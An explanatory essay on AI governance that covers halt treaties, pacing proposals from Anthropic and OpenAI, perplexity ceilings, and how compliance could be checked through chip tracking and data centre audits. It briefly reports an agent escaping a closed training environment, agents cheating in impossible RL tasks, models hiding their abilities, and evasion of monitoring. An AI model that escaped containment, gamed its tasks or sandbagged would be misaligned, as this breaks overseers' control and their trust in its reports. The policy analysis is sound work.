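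The council could restore the original margin by lowering the ban's threshold to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in the first case or 5 × 10²² FLOP in the second. To stay equally strict, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five in the first case or less than one in the second. That would be harder, because MIRI already doubted that inspectors could reliably find clusters of 16.

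Models can now solve harder problems by working on them for longer, which takes more computation after training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warned that this could undermine limits on training, because people could get far more out of a permitted model by running it for longer, or could use its best answers to train a better one.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, tested the first possibility with public benchmark results. Longer reasoning raised scores, but they levelled off in every period studied, and models with more training did better at any given length. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference to perform as well, but the token counts given for one science test,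 1.6 million compared with 111,300, give a ratio of only about 14. At either ratio, nobody can turn a small model into a superintelligence just by having it reason for longer.

The second possibility is more worrying. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance was falling about 73-fold a year, so good training data from existing models is becoming very cheap. The draft counts computation that changes a model's weights, but it is unclear whether that includes computation used beforehand to generate the data with another model. A developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to produce excellent examples and then train on them within the legal limit. Inspectors would see the data in a monitored run, so they should be able to spot this method and reject it, but nobody would be checking runs below 10²² FLOP.

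The most serious problem is **AI that does AI research**. The draft's focus on training rests on the assumption that models can contribute little to AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true, or soon won't be. A halt would therefore also have to cover the use of models that can do AI research.

AI that can do research also undermines enforcement of the research ban, because tracking a few thousand experts works only as long as research needs them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A group with that much hardware could run a large, openly available model as a team of researchers without entering a monitored facility.

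Such a team would still need chips to test its ideas, and with only 16 it would work slowly. The most capable models are also easier to control, because they run in large data centres that belong to a few companies. Inspectors could require those companies to block the use of their models for AI research, much as some already look for users trying to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that checking how people use models would be more invasive than checking training, and say it might become impossible if capabilities keep advancing. This is their main reason for wanting to stop early.

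As written, the draft would probably no longer be enough. It would need lower training limits, a rule for model-generated data, and controls on using the strongest models, including unreleased ones, for AI research. With those changes, it could probably still hold back superintelligence for some years, though not reliably for the decades intended. Waiting makes this harder, because the computation needed for a given capability falls by about 9% each month if efficiency improves threefold a year, and by 22% if it improves 20-fold.

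## Could AI advance at an agreed pace instead of stopping?

A halt would postpone any cure that needs better AI and require the United States and China to agree on a lot at once. Pacing would require less, because companies could keep training better models as long as safety work kept up. Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for this in late 2026. Anthropic's main new idea is to slow the use of AI in AI research, while OpenAI wants a ceiling on capability that rises as safeguards improve.

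### Amodei's three steps

The plan Amodei published in September starts with individual companies and ends with rival states. In the first step, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

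Evaluators who stay at an AI company could see far more than METR's investigators did in six days at OpenAI. They would also know about models the public has never heard of. Anthropic had three of these between August and November, and the latest scored well above its best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors can demand records and order changes, and evaluators who are there by invitation could do neither unless a law gave them those powers.

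In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This may be illegal, because American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks a lot like one. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. A safety motive doesn't necessarily make such an agreement legal, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In June 2026 Anthropic had itself raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

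Governments could remove the antitrust risk in several ways. Congress could exempt safety agreements, or the Justice Department could state in advance that it would not challenge a particular plan. A regulator could also impose the same limit on every company, so that they would not need an agreement. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before working on safety. That is true of anything a company does alone, but agreeing on a shared ceiling or timetable is legally riskier. The employees who wrote to the US government in July wanted more than legal permission. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace frontier AI development as a whole, and asked the government to back an international effort to develop them, Fortune reported.

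The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have states test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

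Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to pace its AI development. By his estimate it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and this advantage matters more as AI takes over research, because the chips then run the AI researchers too. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

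A common speed limit helps whichever country is ahead. If both countries advance at half their present speed, a Chinese company that is seven months behind will need 14 months to reach the level American companies have today. A ceiling on capability helps the country that is behind, because the leader has to wait at the ceiling while others catch up. China will therefore probably find a ceiling easier to accept, while American officials will probably prefer a common speed limit.

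### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In September, Anthropic's head of public policy had already called for compulsory testing and a power to block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe.

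The speed limit, the most original of the five, is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei proposes this as a line somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, AI companies have used AI for years in small ways, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other, a model could build its successor without anyone understanding how, and the successor could do the same. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

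The wait is not lost time, since researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of w days, the company then makes the progress that the new model would have allowed in w/k days, so the real delay is:

w × (1 − 1/k)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
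| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows progress only a little while each model helps with research slightly more than the last, and slows it more as AI takes over the research. This is sensible because the danger grows in the same way. The wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it helps build its successors. However, a company could try to avoid the rule by training a series of models, each only a little better than the one before, so the agency would have to compare each model with those the company had already cleared for research use.

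Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

### OpenAI's ceiling

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit.

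Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei in writing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building AI with no limit on its capability. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

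Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text, though OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop. When an agent got out of a closed training environment in September, the company says, it temporarily halted both training and tests of its strongest models. Altman and Brockman argue that such pauses put careful companies at a disadvantage, so they want shared rules.

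### Perplexity, with an example

Setting a ceiling requires a scale, and OpenAI chose perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model reads the start of a sentence and assigns probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%, in turn, to the four words that actually come next. The product of these probabilities is 0.01, or one in 100. Perplexity is the fourth root of 100, about 3.2, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 3.2 equally likely words. A better model might give the same four words 50%, 50%, 80% and 20%. The product is then one in 25, and the perplexity falls to about 2.2.

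Researchers usually report this number's natural logarithm, which is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It is about 1.15 for the first model and 0.80 for the second. Real tests use far more text and split it into tokens, which are often shorter than words.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for perplexity on the grounds that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers' other methods mainly harness that intelligence. He also published OpenAI's results. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

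Models may reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate where to set a ceiling.

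### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but finds three faults with perplexity as the basis for a limit.

The first is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

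| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A ceiling that barred models below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140. Low perplexity is good evidence that a model is capable, but a capable model can also have high perplexity.

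Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. Developers normally want their models to do well on tests, but a ceiling would give them a reason to make models score worse. One crude way would be to mix 10% random guesses into a model's predictions. This would raise its log-perplexity by about 0.1, enough to make a model at 0.76 look roughly like GPT-4.5, and the developer could remove the guesses afterwards. Evaluators inside the company should catch this, but they might miss the subtler changes to training that Kaplan has in mind. Each company also measures perplexity on its own data (OpenAI uses its own computer code), so a common test would be needed before a common ceiling could be set.

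Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Impossible tasks in ExploitGym similarly led OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat.

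Still, a ceiling could slow AI without stopping it. In the LessWrong post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with published weights and found that, at a given perplexity, their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed ceiling would produce roughly one year's normal progress, a delay of about a year (six to 16 months given the uncertainty). Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so neatly, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

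### What else could governments limit?

Each of the other possible measures has its own weakness:

| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Known before training starts | Better algorithms get more out of the same amount |
| Perplexity | Reflects better algorithms and data | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
| Benchmark scores | Cover the finished model | Available only after training, and a model could hide its abilities |
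| Share of AI research done by AI | Tracks the process most likely to run out of control | Hard to define, and only the companies have the data |

Training compute looks like a weaker basis for limits than it did a year ago. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an older model, took about five times that much. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have blocked Grok 4 but allowed several models more capable than it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough to avoid the problem for now, but it is meant for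 halting AI development, not for advancing at an agreed pace.

Kaplan would measure three things besides perplexity: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual tests.

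The research measure is the most relevant to preventing a takeover, but the least ready to put into law. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, and a company near a legal limit would argue for the method that gave the lowest one. The waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because inspectors would need to know only whether anyone had used a particular model for capability research during that period, which they could check in the company's records.

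### One shared project

States could also pace AI by building it together. Such proposals are often named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954 to build machines none of them could easily afford alone. But "CERN for AI" can mean different things. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a joint laboratory for safety research, with access to large amounts of compute and the most advanced models. They worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a European-led laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI.

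The second kind adds a competitor, which usually makes disaster more likely in the *Racing to the Precipice* model. In that model, a European laboratory would help only if it replaced other projects or persuaded them to slow down.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Its member states would fund it jointly, share its benefits and ban such work everywhere else, though private companies could still build narrow AI. Without competitors, MAGIC's scientists could take as long as they needed to work on safety.

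CERN is not a close model for MAGIC. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results public, while MAGIC would have to keep its models secret, since anyone who stole the weights could run them. MAGIC would also need much the same worldwide ban and inspections as MIRI's treaty, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss how to make that politically possible. The main difference between the two plans is that MIRI would allow a joint project only after a long halt and much better alignment research, whereas MAGIC could continue frontier work from the start.

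A single project reduces the number of chances for a takeover. If five separate projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project with the same risk. But a single project would also give whoever controlled it extraordinary power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argue against merging Western efforts largely for this reason, since rival companies can now check one another and a merged project would have no equal. They also doubt that merging would end the race, because China might respond by speeding up. Altman and Brockman also say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

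Joint control could limit abuse of power if no member could train or run the strongest models without the others' consent. This veto might protect members from one another, but it would do less to protect people in countries outside the project, or citizens whose governments agreed to use AI against them. A shared project is easier to justify the more the danger of AI takeover outweighs the danger of people abusing power.

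### Is pacing too weak?

Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay, he changed the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations of Claude, waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that loss by only 84 days.

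Even that overstates the time gained, as Häggström recognises, because it assumes no progress during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain would be 42 days. The legal version would gain more, but still much less than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. If each 90-day wait gained 45 days, it would take eight generations to gain a year. The speed limit could gain the time he wants only if the agency lengthened the wait considerably, or if other limits provided most of the delay.

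Häggström supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which its advocates call SURA. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Mowshowitz also objects to the Race to the Top. He argues that by staying in front, Anthropic encourages other companies both to copy its safety practices and to hurry towards superintelligence. In his view, the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate".

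Amodei argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But a company can reach that conclusion too late, and the evaluators it invites in cannot make it stop. Pacing is most convincing as protection if someone outside the company can force a stop.

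### Whom does pacing protect?

Other critics think the companies are protecting themselves. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced its waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not expect the waiting period to hurt the company much.

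Karpf still agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and a law that bound Anthropic along with everyone else, which Amodei asks for, would largely meet that objection. Altman and Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, also endorsed a slower pace, although Musk has his own interest because he rents data centre capacity to Anthropic.

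Whether a limit protects the leading companies depends on its design. A cap on AI capability would shrink their lead, since competitors could keep improving until they reached it. If every company had to advance at the same speed, the leaders would stay ahead. Expensive audits would burden small developers most, unless the law applied only to the most capable models.

Palihapitiya has a stronger argument about open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can stop other people from using it for AI research or send evaluators to watch everyone who does. An industry-wide waiting period would therefore have to delay the publication of any model that advanced the frontier. Most users could tolerate a delay of 60 to 90 days, but a capability ceiling could keep such a model from the public for years while the company that built it studied it privately. Smaller companies and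 university researchers would have good reason to ask who was checking what that company did with it.

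## How could countries check that others comply?

Verifying an AI agreement starts with chips, because frontier models need large numbers of them and inspectors can count them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a review for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, but mostly by sending inspectors into data centres, because most of the more advanced verification technology needs years of development. They assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, so a check that catches smugglers may not be good enough for a treaty.

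### At the factory

A few companies control the steps needed to make advanced AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip, or to stop production altogether if tracking fails.

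*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggested inspecting chip factories to find out how much they produce. Inspectors could compare different records, such as a plant's deliveries of parts and its reported output. Each H100 contains five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a packaging plant received a million stacks and reported making 150,000 H100s, which would use 750,000, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 250,000.

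Governments could start inspecting chip factories now, though both China and Taiwan would have to open theirs. Chipmakers would have to reveal who their customers are and how many chips they make, but not their chip designs. Secret factories are not yet a serious worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build secretly today.

### Between the factory and the data centre

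Most existing chips were made without any such tracking. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total. Governments could find more, since they can demand company records. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips could remain unaccounted for.

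Smuggling makes compliance harder to check. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for about 28,000 clusters of 16 chips, the size above which MIRI's draft requires monitoring.

The simplest remedy is a register of who owns each chip and where it is. Owners would report every sale and move, and inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. If 1% of the chips registered at a site are missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is:

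1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 chips this is 95%, whether the site is supposed to hold 10,000 chips or 100,000. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register in less than a year. The register would show a rival state how much computing power a country has and where, which some governments would consider a military secret.

Chips could also help confirm their location. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by cable. This could show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore is not in Beijing, though it doesn't identify the building the chip is in.

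The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to establish where their chips are through inspections, written statements or signals of this kind. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said that some foreign cloud companies must use its software to verify the identity and location of their chips, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports.

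Software that helps the US government find smuggled chips may well be ready. A treaty would also need chips whose cryptographic keys a state's best engineers cannot extract, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough. They expected more secure chips to take at least two years. China would have to trust a location system designed by an American company, or the two countries would have to design one together.

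### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of images but missed every smaller one. Smaller sites are harder to identify because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

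Electricity records could also help inspectors find data centres, if the host country shares them. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but visiting every site above 100 kilowatts would require a far larger inspectorate.

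All this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They used only public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than academics can.

Both papers therefore treat chip tracking as more dependable than searching for buildings. If inspectors account for every new chip, they only have to search for chips hidden before the agreement began.

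### How small a hidden site could matter

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, using 16-bit arithmetic. In practice, training might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen chips then perform:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second

At that rate, they take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts under MIRI's draft, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches 10²⁴ in seven hours. These figures are about two and a half times those in the draft's timetable, which assumes faster arithmetic.

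| H100s | Power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Yes, and difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Resembles an ordinary large building |
| 100 | 100 kW | 3 days | 9½ months | Hardly |
| 16 | 16 kW | 18 days | 5 years | No |

The smallest site that matters depends on how long it could stay hidden and what its owner wants to train. About 80 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and 40 could do it in two. Satellites are unlikely to detect a site of either size.

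But a model of that size would be far behind today's best. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of what Grok 4 took, needs about 8,000 chips to finish within a year. A project that large is close to the size satellites can already find, so keeping it secret would carry a real risk of discovery. If algorithms improve threefold a year, though, an equally capable model would need only about 2,600 chips after one year and 900 after two, so a check that works when the treaty starts could stop working while the treaty is still in force.

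### Inspectors inside the data centre

Counting chips would not show whether a country is training a forbidden model, because the same chip can run a hospital's chatbot one day and train such a model the next. Missile limits can be checked by counting, since each missile counts towards the limit whatever its owner intends. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. This is a serious objection to any agreement that only counts chips, but a weaker one if inspectors can also find out what the chips are doing.

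States can refuse an agreement because of the inspections it would require. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty signed that summer still allowed underground tests.

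Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in data centres, putting up cameras, checking the cables and recording who goes in and out. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and suggests that an AI treaty combine three layers of inspection.

None of this shows what a running chip is calculating. Scher and colleagues propose that owners switch off their chips if inspectors cannot be sure the chips are obeying the rules. Inspectors could easily verify that the chips stay off and would learn almost nothing else, but the shutdown would also deprive people of the AI services that the draft is meant to preserve.

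Naci Cankaya of MIRI has proposed a way to keep the chips running. The design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) works like this:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables copy all the traffic that passes through them.
2. The copies stay with the owner. The inspecting state receives only a hash of each record, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can work out the data from the hash, but any later change to the data would produce a different hash.
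3. The inspecting state picks some records at random, and the owner puts those records into a sealed computer with no outside connection.
4. The sealed computer checks them against their hashes, reruns the work and gives an answer in a form agreed in advance, such as "permitted" or "not permitted".

By the same arithmetic as for missing chips, if 1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, a random audit of 300 records has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. A fairly small number of audits could therefore make detection likely enough to deter cheating, as long as the devices record everything.

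The system also has to handle false alarms. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it wrongly flagged one in 100,000, every million would produce ten false alarms. A state that treated every alarm as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but it would miss real cheating if it dismissed them all as faults. Cankaya wants both sides to test the equipment for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate an alarm.

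He also wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion, so 1% would be $31 million. That seems affordable for a company that can buy that many chips.

Another approach attaches a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that disables the chip if opened. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated one to two years to develop a version for existing chips, and another year to make and install it. Each side would need to be sure the other had not hidden anything in the design. Cankaya tries to avoid this problem by having each side rely on digital equipment it made itself, with only simple analogue parts in common.

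### Telling training from inference

During training, large groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Inference doesn't change the weights, so it normally sends far less data between chips.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow connections between groups. If each group could send out one megabyte a second, it could send about 250,000 tokens of text every second. The adjustments for a model with 100 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes, so sending one set would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of sets. Inspectors could enforce the limit through the network equipment without reading anyone's data, and engineers could probably build the system with minor changes to existing technology.

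However, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. Slow connections between groups would be a strong safeguard for an agreement that allowed training up to 10²⁶ FLOP, because one group would need over 60 years to reach that limit. Under MIRI's much lower limit, the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need additional checks.

Countries might also be able to classify what chips are doing from their power use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes early work on this method. The readings are too coarse to reveal much about a company's secrets, which also means they can't settle every question about compliance.

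Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful, because the model's many attempts at each problem are inference and can take up most of the computation. The same is true when a company uses one model to write training data for another. Even an inspector who could perfectly separate training from inference would still need to know what the inference was for.

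Rerunning a sample of the work gives much more detail. To check inference, the sealed computer runs the declared model on the same input and compares the outputs. To check training, it starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats the next stretch of training on the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

But the same calculation does not always give exactly the same result. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds the numbers in order, but 1,010 when it adds the two fours first. AI chips keep more digits, but the order can vary from one run to the next, and a small difference can change the next word a model produces. At the AViD workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that deals with this problem for inference. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reply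 recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

The owner must also trust the sealed computer to keep secrets, and the inspecting state must trust its answers. Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for one, because they prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. They used to take many orders of magnitude longer than the inference they checked, but the gap has narrowed over the past two years.

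### Checking a ban on research

Research leaves fewer traces than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of those methods, developers had used fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

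Secret researchers would still need a lot of chips to find useful ideas, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If inspectors reviewed the code for every training run on monitored chips, they could also spot new methods. A secret laboratory that discovered a method might then lack enough unmonitored chips to use it at scale without being detected.

Scher lists 28 possible checks and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

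Whistleblowing works better against large projects than small ones. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is then 87% for a project of 200 people, but only 10% for a project of ten. The true chance per person is unknown and probably varies widely between countries, but a project large enough to build a frontier model would involve many people who could report it.

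Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so. To prevent intimidation, an official from the researcher's own country could sit in on the interview. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

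Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring, chip rentals and payments. They already do this to find secret weapons programmes, but Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect because it needs little equipment.

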